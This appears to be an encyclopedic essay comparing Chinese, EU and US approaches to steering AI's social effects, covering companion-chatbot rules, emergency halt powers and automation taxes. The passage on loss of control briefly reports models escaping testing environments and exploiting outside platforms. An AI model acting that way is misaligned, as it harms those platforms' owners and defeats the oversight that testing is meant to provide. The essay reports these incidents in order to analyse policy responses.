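# State-led management of the long-term social effects of AI, from social alienation to existential risk

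## What state management of AI's social effects means

State management of AI's social effects, or state steering for short, is deliberate government action to change how artificial intelligence alters society, beyond enforcing general laws such as those on fraud or negligence. It ranges from very small commands to very large ones. Since 15 July 2026, China has required providers of AI companions, which are chatbots with a personality designed for a continuing emotional relationship with the user, to remind users of the time whenever they have talked for more than two hours without a break. Article 18 of the rules, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives in full Japanese translation, applies this duty to every user, whether or not they are dependent on the companion.

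A bill from US Representative Lori Trahan, which Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a laboratory to stop training a model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, its release, or its use inside the company that made it after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

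State management of AI can mean requiring a pop-up window or ordering a halt to a training run, which are very different measures. People who argue over whether the state should "manage AI" often have only one of them in mind.

### The range of harms

Dependence and isolation are among the smaller-scale effects. They harm users of AI companions and the families and friends those users withdraw from. They build up over weeks or months of daily use, and most people, though not all, can recover by stopping. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) recounts the case of a Florida teenager who died by suicide. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that an AI character had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and the parties settled. Chinese policy discussions often cite the case, although no incident in China has received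 comparable publicity.

Job loss first affects workers whose tasks AI takes over, then the places that depend on their wages. It happens over months or years, as employers adopt the technology. A government can replace lost income fairly quickly, but it is harder to restore a trade that someone practised for thirty years. Job loss and deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people no longer use, are everyday harms, meaning that they are spread across ordinary use of AI and can't be traced to a single moment of disaster.

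Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. It would affect nearly everyone over years or decades, and it would get harder to reverse as the people who wanted to reverse it lost influence.

Catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, causes harm faster, within hours or weeks. The victims may never have used the system involved. Societies can rebuild afterwards, but the deaths are permanent. The FRONTIER Act summary defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

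Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Smaller, related incidents have already happened. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. These incidents harmed the platforms' owners, but a full loss of control could harm everyone. It could begin suddenly or slowly, and would leave little chance of recovery because people could no longer correct or stop the systems.

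Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, the most extreme outcome considered here, or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Either gradual disempowerment or loss of control could lead to such an outcome.

Legal definitions divide this range in odd places. The FRONTIER Act's term covers anything from fifty casualties to eight billion, and includes both misuse and loss of control. But the words "in a single incident" exclude harm that accumulates. A decade of rising loneliness would not count, nor would a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines, however far it went.

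Whether a harm can be reversed matters more for policy than how large it is. If a government gets a rule on AI companions wrong, it can amend the rule after seeing the results. To prevent an irreversible harm, it has to act before the harm occurs, on evidence that will look thin to skeptics. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to separate risks, whose probability and impact a regulator can estimate, from deep uncertainties, where it can estimate neither. Fry argues that some AI technologies belong in the second group. That would make it hard to apply a law like the FRONTIER Act, whose July version defines adequate mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because someone would have to estimate both.

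Experts disagree about whether social harms or existential risks deserve attention first. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in two rounds in mid-2024. In the first round, 36% expected AI's impact over two decades to be transformative and 18% expected extreme risks. Several respondents said they worried more about near- and mid-term social risks than existential ones. Respondents picked concentration of power most often as a danger to democratic societies, at 55%. The panel was small, included almost no one from industry, and answered two years before the escapes of 2026. The results fairly reflect the priorities of one policy community at that date, but they don't show how likely any of the harms are.

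### The instruments of the state

The mildest measure a government can take is to require companies to disclose information. Disclosure works through the people who read it, such as a user who logs off, a journalist, or a regulator who decides to investigate. China's two-hour reminder is in this category because the user remains free to keep talking. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules are too. They require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which it identifies as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

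Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it occurs, usually enforced through lawsuits. The company chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail. Ordinary negligence law already imposes some liability, but it becomes steering when a legislature writes special rules for AI. California did so in SB-243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots, which gives users a right to sue. Liability depends on a victim who can prove what caused the injury and a defendant who can pay for it. The cause of long-term isolation is hard to prove, and a company would struggle to pay for the harm from a pandemic.

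A technical standard is a detailed document that says how to meet a general legal requirement and how to test whether it has been met. China relies heavily on them. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI required companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but did not say how to test compliance. According to Singer and Sheehan, that guidance came months later from TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards, in a document on how to check training data and model outputs for illegal content. Much of what a rule requires in practice therefore depends on the standard, as does much of officials' freedom to be sensible or overbearing.

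Under prior approval, a company has to satisfy a regulator before it releases a product. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because no later order can recall the copies. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff has introduced in the US Senate, would require approval before the release of an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). How well such a requirement works depends on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would make developers submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead anyway, so the requirement's force would depend on the centre's staff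 and tools. The European panel similarly judged that whether AI law lasts will depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical detail.

Bans remove an option. The EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring, among other uses, and China forbids companies to offer minors a virtual partner or virtual relative. A halt order is a ban with a time limit. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a rival plan that would give similar emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Limits can also apply to speed. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would allow CAISI to hold companies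 to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, though most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Taxes and subsidies leave companies free to choose but change what each choice costs. A government could tax the computing power used to train AI, pay employers to keep workers on, or fund resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it rather than prevent it at the source. Governments can also steer companies through encouragement alone. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), an article in the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, notes that China's rules on AI companions invite providers to expand into childcare and company for the elderly. The rules therefore treat emotional AI both as a hazard and as a service the state wants more of.

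Public ownership is the most extensive form of state management. The state runs the laboratory or the computers itself and directs them as their owner, so it has no private firm to regulate, but there is also no separation between the regulator and the regulated. Partial versions have been proposed. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

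### Three scales of heavy-handedness

From here on, "heavy-handed", usually just a term of abuse, describes state management that scores high on three scales, which can vary separately. The first is how detailed the commands are. A law may name a result and leave the method open, or it may prescribe the interval between pop-ups. The second is how early control comes, whether before release or after harm. The third is how little courts, the press and voters can check the state when it oversteps. The heavy-handed model therefore combines detailed commands, prior approval and administrative enforcement with few independent checks on the state.

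China comes closest to that model. It has detailed rules, safety assessments before launch, and enforcement by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), its main internet and AI content regulator. It is also a one-party state where judges, newspapers and voters cannot overrule the leadership. The European Union's rules are less detailed than China's but more detailed than California's. The EU requires checks before high-risk systems reach the market, but its regulators answer to independent courts and an elected parliament. California relies mostly on lawsuits after the fact, and courts, a free press and elections restrain its officials.

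The size of the fines is a poor measure of state management. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the top fine under the companion rules at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for a violation that endangers life or health and causes harm. Breaking a FRONTIER Act halt order could cost $10 million per violation per day. A Chinese provider has more to fear from an order to stop the service or removal from the app stores, which must check that an app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

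The content of a rule also doesn't determine whether the state is managing AI's social effects. California's companion law and China's rules both require a reminder to take a break, after three hours in California and two in China. But an injured user in California can sue the company, while enforcement in China runs mainly through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

Positions on the scales are also changing. In November 2026 California's government published recommendations, not yet law, under which the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and release, order emergency shutdowns, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These would move California far up the first two scales but leave its position on the third unchanged. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want something similar at the federal level. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer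 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process". Due process might resemble the procedure in the FRONTIER Act, under which the developer could demand a speedy hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, and a federal court could review it.

A democracy can also fall short on the third scale. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's arrangements for new models as a de facto licensing system based on a framework that the administration had not published as of October. Until the framework is published, voters and journalists can do little to check it.

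### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement over state management of AI's social effects is about values, such as how much liberty to give up for safety, but a good part is about five questions of fact.

- Do rules on AI companions reduce isolation? A reminder may get someone to close the app. It does not supply a friend to call instead.
- Do limits on use work at all? Governments have tried them on video games and social media, and users have had years to find ways around them.
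- Can a government manage AI's effect on jobs? It would need to know which work is going and have something better to offer than delay.
- Can one system of rules cover both everyday and catastrophic harms? Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may suit continuing harms to individuals and technical prescription may suit larger threats. They offer this as a possibility, and they say that neither the Chinese nor the Californian approach to companions has had a test at scale.
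- Do centralised states handle long-term risks well? Leaders who face no election can plan for decades, and they can also punish the official who brings bad news.

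## The case for a strong steering state, as China's government makes it

China's government holds that the authority that promotes AI should also manage its effects on society, because neither task can succeed for long without the other. In this view, if the state holds AI back, the country stays poorer and dependent on foreign technology, with fewer resources to protect people. If the state spreads AI but ignores the consequences, fraud, unemployment and public anger will eventually stop the spread. Companies have little reason to prepare for harms to other people, whereas a single authority does, at least in principle, and can also control how quickly those harms arrive.

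### Development and security

Officials express this view in the phrase "development and security". China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the government to "attaching equal importance to development and security", in the translation in Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures*. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the phrase can cover a faulty medical chatbot, a cyberattack and a threat to the Communist Party's rule.

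Some officials treat development as a form of security. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that an official named Wang gave a speech on the principles behind China's planned AI law, including that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity of all. He warned that too much concern for safety could leave the country stagnant and uncompetitive. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry, gives safety and development more equal weight. In an interview excerpted in China Daily, Wang Jiangping (2026) said that strict regulation and fast development are not opposing options, but conceded that regulations lag behind the technology.

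The security half of the phrase rests on a duty to keep order. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the country's most important political meeting of 2024 made oversight of AI safety a national priority and classed it with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. A speaker in *AI Policy in China* explains that official study materials on the meeting, which Xi Jinping co-edited, call for forward-looking prevention. People expect a government to build flood defences before a flood, and by classing AI safety with natural disasters, the Party applies the same expectation to AI.

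Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, trace that expectation to a much older "Sage-King" tradition, in which a wise ruler earns legitimacy by leading society towards an ideal order. They argue that this tradition makes strong state leadership in technology acceptable to the Chinese public. If they are right, this helps explain why the government can act quickly, but it is not evidence that its policies are the right ones.

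The best argument for planning AI and its consequences together comes from Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) rejects the idea that technology determines its own social effects. His main example is the car, which was a toy for the rich for its first decade or two. It became a transport system only after governments built roads and introduced driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws, and businesses supplied petrol stations, loans and insurance. Xue thinks today's language models are at the stage of the early car engine. They still need rules on who owns data and who pays when a system fails, along with auditing, certification and public trust.

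Xue's example supports an active state more than it supports a single steering authority. Most of the story takes place in the United States, where private firms, states and the federal government each built part of the system. It also includes large later effects that traffic law did not prevent, such as car-dependent suburbs and a world order shaped by oil.

### How a rule develops

China usually starts with a broad regulation from the CAC, and TC260 then adds a detailed standard. According to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a company must pass a security review and register the underlying algorithm with the CAC before it offers a generative AI service to the public. CAC teams later inspect services for compliance. Regulators use what they learn to revise the rule or write the next one.

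The 2023 generative AI rules went through all these stages. The CAC's first draft, in April, required companies to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) recount how scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The CAC accepted many of the suggestions in July, and TC260's standard then gave developers a clearer, though still burdensome, way to comply. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

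So a one-party state can take criticism and change a bad draft within three months. But the critics who succeeded were companies and well-placed academics, and ordinary users have no comparable way to influence drafts. Some of these academics also help to write standards. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, leads a data-protection project for the national information security standards committee, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Hong Yanqing*.

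The rules on labelling AI-generated content show the method working over a longer period. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, finds the first version in an autumn 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which regulators barely enforced. A second regulation, on "deep synthesis", China's term for deepfakes and similar media, took effect in January 2023. It made service providers responsible for labelling content clearly, detecting and correcting misinformation, and supervising both the technology's suppliers and its users.

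In March 2025 regulators adopted a separate measure on labelling, supported by national standards. From September 2025, providers had to attach both a visible label, such as a notice that AI generated an image, and machine-readable metadata inside the file. Regulators took four years to turn a general duty that companies could ignore into a requirement specific enough for engineers to implement and inspectors to check.

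That is good evidence that repeated revision makes rules more precise, but it doesn't show that labels have reduced deception, which was their purpose. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) calls labelling a cornerstone of China's approach to AI content but offers no measure of its effect on the public.

### The regulator and the planner

Two powerful agencies with different jobs steer AI in China, rather than a single authority. The CAC began by managing internet content. It became the dominant technology regulator between 2020 and 2022, during a campaign in which the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped Ant Group's stock market listing. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planner, had done little on AI until 2023.

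ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the balance between them. Chinese leaders saw that their companies had fallen behind, just as the economy was weakening and new US export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. Growth fell to 3.1% that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. According to Sheehan, the leadership decided that it could not leave AI policy mainly to a regulator focused on control, and made the NDRC the coordinator for AI issues, probably in the second half of 2023. The NDRC signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and signing order signals influence in China's bureaucracy. The government also began to require checks on how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence.

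Nobody outside the government seems sure how the coordination works. Sheehan guesses that a small committee of agencies does it under an NDRC leader. Sheehan has also heard that the two agencies are swapping roles, with the CAC now offering to help companies comply and the NDRC, which has to worry about employment, growing more anxious about AI. Sheehan says the second half of that account is based on rumour.

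A defender of the Chinese model could call this a sensible division of labour under one leadership. But Singer and Sheehan, who divide policy since 2017 into periods of looser and tighter control, find that the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. If so, the strictness of the rules depends partly on the leadership's confidence, which can rise or fall without any change in the danger to the public. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 complicated the pattern, because it restored the leadership's technological confidence while the economy remained weak.

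### The AI+ plan and Xi's speech

In August 2025 the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI+ plan, set out how fast the government wants AI to spread. It covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

| Date | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70% penetration of new smart devices and AI agents |
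| 2030 | More than 90% penetration, with the AI economy a major source of growth |
| 2035 | Full entry into a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" |

The plan does not define penetration, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether they have met the targets. It puts the NDRC in charge of overall coordination and tells regions to adapt the plan to local conditions, which in practice means that regions compete. Even before the plan appeared, Liaoning province had promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

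Some passages of the plan address possible harms. The State Council calls for risk warnings, emergency response, better systems for security assessment and filing, and in-depth "AI social experiments". On jobs, it combines employment risk assessment with a promise to guide innovation towards areas that create work. The two available translations differ on whether officials should assess the risks that AI poses to employment or use AI to assess employment risks. The plan sets numerical targets for adoption but none for reducing harm, and only the last of its 14 numbered sections deals mainly with the risks of AI systems.

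Xi Jinping said more about those risks at the opening ceremony of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and to encourage open-source AI (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop both fast and steadily. Nine days earlier, in a speech to China's scientists, he had called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026).

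Specialists disagree about how much the Shanghai speech changed. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She cautions that "controllable" has meant several things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group links the new tone to the progress of Chinese models, which are now close enough to the frontier for their safety to matter, but notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. Until those requirements change, the speech is better evidence of the leadership's concerns than of its future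 actions.

### Whether rules can keep pace with diffusion

In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer is more concerned about the AI+ plan succeeding than failing. The plan could fail because of too little venture capital, wasteful competition between local governments, or technical bottlenecks. But if it works, rapid adoption could disrupt society faster than "even an adaptive authoritarian state can manage". A student who enters university at 18 might find the whole field transformed by 22. If jobs for graduates disappear, the government's own plan will have hastened a new threat to stability. Because growth and disruption would both come from rapid adoption, the state could not easily speed up one without the other.

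Singer does not think this outcome is inevitable, since AI may create jobs nobody can yet imagine and China is already planning to reform its university majors. Chinese officials also know about the problem, and experts convened by TC260 have discussed falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on AI companions, and terrorists' possible use of open-weight models.

Without mentioning Singer, Zhang Linghan in effect replies that China doesn't need to foresee every effect of AI, because it responds to concrete problems as they appear, regulates particular uses, and builds each rule on the previous one. This approach is "small, fast and targeted". It has also become faster. Labelling took four years, but the companion rules took less than seven months to go from a public draft on 27 December 2025 to legal force on 15 July 2026. The state can act even faster when the order is simple. In 2025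 Chinese companies had to turn off AI functions across the country during the four days of the university entrance exam, to prevent cheating.

This reply is convincing for rules about products, which officials can amend once they see the results. It is weaker for the changes Singer has in mind, because a graduate cannot recover four years of study when the government revises its policy. The timetable also weakens the reply, because the AI+ plan allowed a little over two years to reach 70% penetration, not much more than half the time it took to settle the labelling rules.

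Zhang praises rules that answer observable risks "rather than hypothetical future scenarios", but according to the Party's study materials, officials should prevent risks before they materialise. To follow both, a government has to decide early which harms it could reverse later, and the success of the labelling rules is weak evidence that it can make that judgement.

### Where the state's aims differ from users' welfare

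A state can manage AI well but for purposes its citizens would not choose. Singer and Sheehan found that CAC audits concentrated on whether chatbots gave appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. A model could do very well on that test and still give dangerous advice to a depressed teenager. In Chen's summary, the companion rules aim to safeguard national security and public interests and to protect citizens' rights, in that order, though the order alone proves little.

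Singer and Sheehan also suggest that regulators relaxed a little after 2023 because a chatbot that says something forbidden about Tiananmen says it to one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions. That makes private conversation less dangerous to the Party but not to the user, since emotional dependence develops in this kind of one-to-one exchange.

Angela Zhang (2024) goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that China's recent AI rules gave the public little protection and served mainly to inform and coordinate the industry so that it could grow. The rules on AI companions are the best evidence that this has begun to change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft of those rules as a significant expansion from content controls towards a broader range of social harms.

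Even there, the government has interests of its own, which it can pursue without asking users what they want. It wants more marriages and births, so an adult who prefers an AI partner to marriage is a problem for population policy, though that adult may be content. It also has an ageing population to support, and an elderly person who talks to a machine every day, who may be lonely, costs the state less than one who needs a carer. Like the companion rules, the AI+ plan encourages AI companionship for elderly people, including AI for "emotional comfort".

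The duty to keep order can also lead the state to treat complaints as something to manage. Sheehan reports that the Party now worries about people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as the job losses themselves. The official *Science and Technology Daily* ran the headline "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable." The article told technology companies not to exaggerate what AI can do, and platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use it will be left behind. This may spare some people needless worry. But anxiety is useful information for workers whose jobs are at risk, and a government that calms them faces less pressure to help them.

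## The case for democratic governments changing the direction of AI

Some economists and computer scientists in the United States agree with Xue Lan that a technology's effects on society are a matter of choice, but they want elected governments to make the choice. They argue that AI could develop in several directions, that companies are pushing it too far towards replacing people, and that public policy can change this.

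In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the Stanford economist Unger and the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan oppose what they call technological determinism. They say most of Silicon Valley assumes that AI naturally tends towards automation, and that the goal is a system that can do, without help, everything a person can do. Unger and Narayanan consider total automation only one possible direction. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think it takes too large a share of research, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science.

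### Automation and new tasks

The MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the fullest economic version of the argument in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns high pay only if it is both useful and scarce. US air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, mainly because controllers need years of training and crossing guards need a few days.

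They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults but also lets novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, which almost nobody does yet. Only the third is clearly good for workers, because it creates new tasks without devaluing anyone's existing skills.

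New tasks also help explain why two centuries of automation have not made workers unnecessary. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century. Wages eventually recovered as railways, new factories and offices created skilled jobs. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But most of the new work since 1980 has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs. These often require a degree, so they did little to help displaced factory and office workers. Labour's share of the value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016.

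This history is good evidence that the balance between automation and new tasks can change, but weaker evidence that a government can change it on purpose.

### Harms that companies do not pay for

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give several reasons why a company might not buy the tool that raises its output most. Workers with rare knowledge can demand a share of the profits, so a manager may automate their jobs to weaken their position, even if total output falls. The largest AI firms have built their businesses around automation software, and start-ups that hope to sell to them do the same. Tools for human workers also look like a poor investment to people who believe machines will soon exceed all human abilities.

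Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, similarly attribute AI patents' emphasis on replacing tasks to rewards for cutting costs. But Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson concede that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, and that their own evidence is anecdotal.

Firms may also automate too much because other firms bear part of the cost. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models N firms whose customers include one another's workers. Automating a task reduces workers' spending by an amount ℓ, but the firm that automates loses only its own share, ℓ/N. A tax of τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/N) would make the firm take the whole loss into account. If there are ten firms and the lost spending is 10, the firm bears 1 and the tax is 9. The tax falls as displaced workers find new jobs.

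The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik is more worried about lost knowledge. In *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, he argues that a person who works through a problem also adds to what others know, and that this benefit disappears when AI supplies the answer. He draws on a model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which general knowledge vanishes in the extreme case. Rodrik calls this a theoretical possibility and says that other assumptions lead to better outcomes.

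Rodrik's case for restraint became stronger as AI improved. In *The Five Stages of AI Grief* (Rodrik, 2026), he recalls believing that people would supply the imagination and AI would carry out the work. He gave up that belief after his chatbot suggested useful new approaches to his research and wrote a detailed policy memo on a shortage of care workers. He now wants deliberate limits on the use of AI, which he compares to performance-enhancing drugs. He likens these limits to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens.

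*Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea* (Sinha, 2026) replies that Ulysses' willpower failed and that other sailors held the ropes. Students and junior lawyers with deadlines have nobody to stop them from relying on AI. Sinha takes aviation as a model, where pilots must log three take-offs and landings every 90 days before carrying passengers. Regulators of other professions could require practitioners to complete a set number of cases, drafts or audits without AI. Such rules would protect patients and clients as well as professionals' skills.

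### How a tax can favour the costlier machine

Suppose a firm pays a worker 50 to do a task, and payroll tax adds 10, so the worker costs the firm 60. A machine that does the same task costs 55. The firm automates and saves 5.

The 10 in tax was a cost to the firm but not to society, because the government could spend it on something else. If the worker's time is worth 50 in its best alternative use, such as caring for a relative, employing the worker uses 50 in resources and the machine uses 55. Replacing the worker with the machine gains the firm 5 but costs the government 10, so society loses 5.

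Taxing the worker and the machine equally changes the firm's choice. If the government abolishes the payroll tax, the worker costs 50 and the machine 55. If it instead puts the same 20% tax on the machine, the worker costs 60 and the machine 66. In both cases the firm keeps the worker. It would still buy a machine that cost 45, and society would gain as a result.

The result also depends on what the displaced worker does next.

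| What the displaced worker does | Value of the worker's time | Cost of the machine | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes another job, where the employer also pays 60 in total | 60 | 55 | Gain of 5 |
| Does something untaxed that is worth the full wage | 50 | 55 | Loss of 5 |
| Finds no job, and values the free time at 20 | 20 | 55 | Loss of 35 |

In the first case, automation moves the worker to a job at least as valuable as the old one, and society benefits. In the last case, the government would have to tax labour less than machines, or subsidise labour, because under equal taxes even the machine that costs 45 would save the firm 5 while society lost 25.

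Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, apply this reasoning to the United States. They estimate that the effective tax rate on labour is 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. In their model, the lowest pay a worker would accept for an hour of work equals the hour's output × (1 − labour-market friction) × (1 − labour tax). Friction is anything that keeps willing people out of work, and it has the same effect as a tax.

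They therefore estimate that the best tax on labour, about 18%, is lower than the best tax on capital, about 27%. Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to those rates would raise employment by 4%, but the gain in welfare would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38% of consumption.

The Tax Foundation, a US tax policy group, rejects the diagnosis and the remedy. Watson argues in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* that firms already deduct wages from taxable profit, so letting them immediately deduct the full price of a machine treats wages and machines alike. But in the example above, the worker would still cost more even if the firm deducted both, because the payroll tax would remain.

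Watson's evidence is harder to dismiss. He cites estimates that US labour taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018, and a study of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 which found that robots raised wages and productivity without reducing total hours worked. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite research that found lower earnings for blue-collar workers in the places that adopted robots most heavily. Both findings about robots could be right, since a country can gain on average while some of its towns lose. However, they concern industrial robots rather than AI.

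### Tools and research agenda

Equal taxes affect which existing machines companies buy, but by funding research, governments can also influence which machines are invented. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that if research on automation crowds out inventions that would help labour more, governments have a reason to redirect research even when taxes are set correctly.

The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose spending some of this money on designing AI that works well with people, because some human-AI teams perform worse than the person or the AI would alone. They suggest competitions with prizes, so that officials don't have to choose the winning design in advance.

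They also want the government to use its power as a buyer. Public insurance pays for 43% of US health spending, and public money covers 92% of school spending. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly all in under a decade. Public money can spread a technology quickly, but choosing how that technology affects jobs is harder.

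Another proposal is to give workers more say in how employers use AI, through unions and other organisations, and to update safety rules to limit intrusive monitoring. In Colombia, the call-centre company Teleperformance has used AI to analyse video from workers' homes and send managers screenshots of people eating at their desks. Workers would probably have objected if they had been given a say in whether to buy the system.

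Unger and Narayanan set out four technical problems for researchers. One is to build "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person can intervene before the work is finished. To build them, developers would need records of how people do each job. Public code repositories provide such records for programming, but law and medicine have nothing comparable.

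They imagine, for example, coding agents that produce only finished programs, with no source code for a human to read. Engineers could not correct or build on the result, so the agents would replace them rather than help them. Slow replies are another problem, because people can delegate work to an agent that takes 20 minutes to reply but cannot have a conversation with it.

Companies are already collecting records of how people do their jobs, often to automate those jobs. A government that funded more of these records could not be sure whether it was supporting automation or another use. Unger and Narayanan call their plan "bottom-up, market-driven". They agree with the economists that AI's direction can change, but rely less on the state to change it.

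### Can officials tell which uses help workers?

The economist Joshua Gans is skeptical of proposals for pro-worker AI. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he finds a paradox in the definition of the term, because a tool that spreads a skill to more people also makes that skill less scarce. Schools do the same, and few people call universal education bad for workers. Gans argues that economists should first identify the harm that the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and that the pro-worker proposals mostly skip this step.

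Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give some of the best evidence for his doubts. They compare an AI assistant that helps cleaners with disabilities plan their tasks with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and say the difference is one of "intention". An official could approve the cleaners' assistant and later find an employer using it the way Amazon uses its app.

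The best reply is that some of the tools, such as taxing workers and machines equally, don't require officials to judge which AI products are pro-worker. Acemoglu told Brookings, which published the tax paper, that removing tax distortions means "leaving automation decisions in the private sector". The lost spending and lost knowledge described above also answer Gans's demand for an unpriced harm, though both still rest mainly on theory.

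This reply does not cover a special tax on automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo propose a tax of about 10% if broader tax reform proves impossible. It would apply only to machines doing tasks at which people have an advantage, so officials would have to identify those tasks. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics consider automation taxes hard to define and administer. *The AI Layoff Trap* acknowledges that a government would have to observe how much each firm automates, although purchasing records may make this easier. The wider claim that governments know too little to steer AI at all needs a separate answer.

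### If AI can do most expert work

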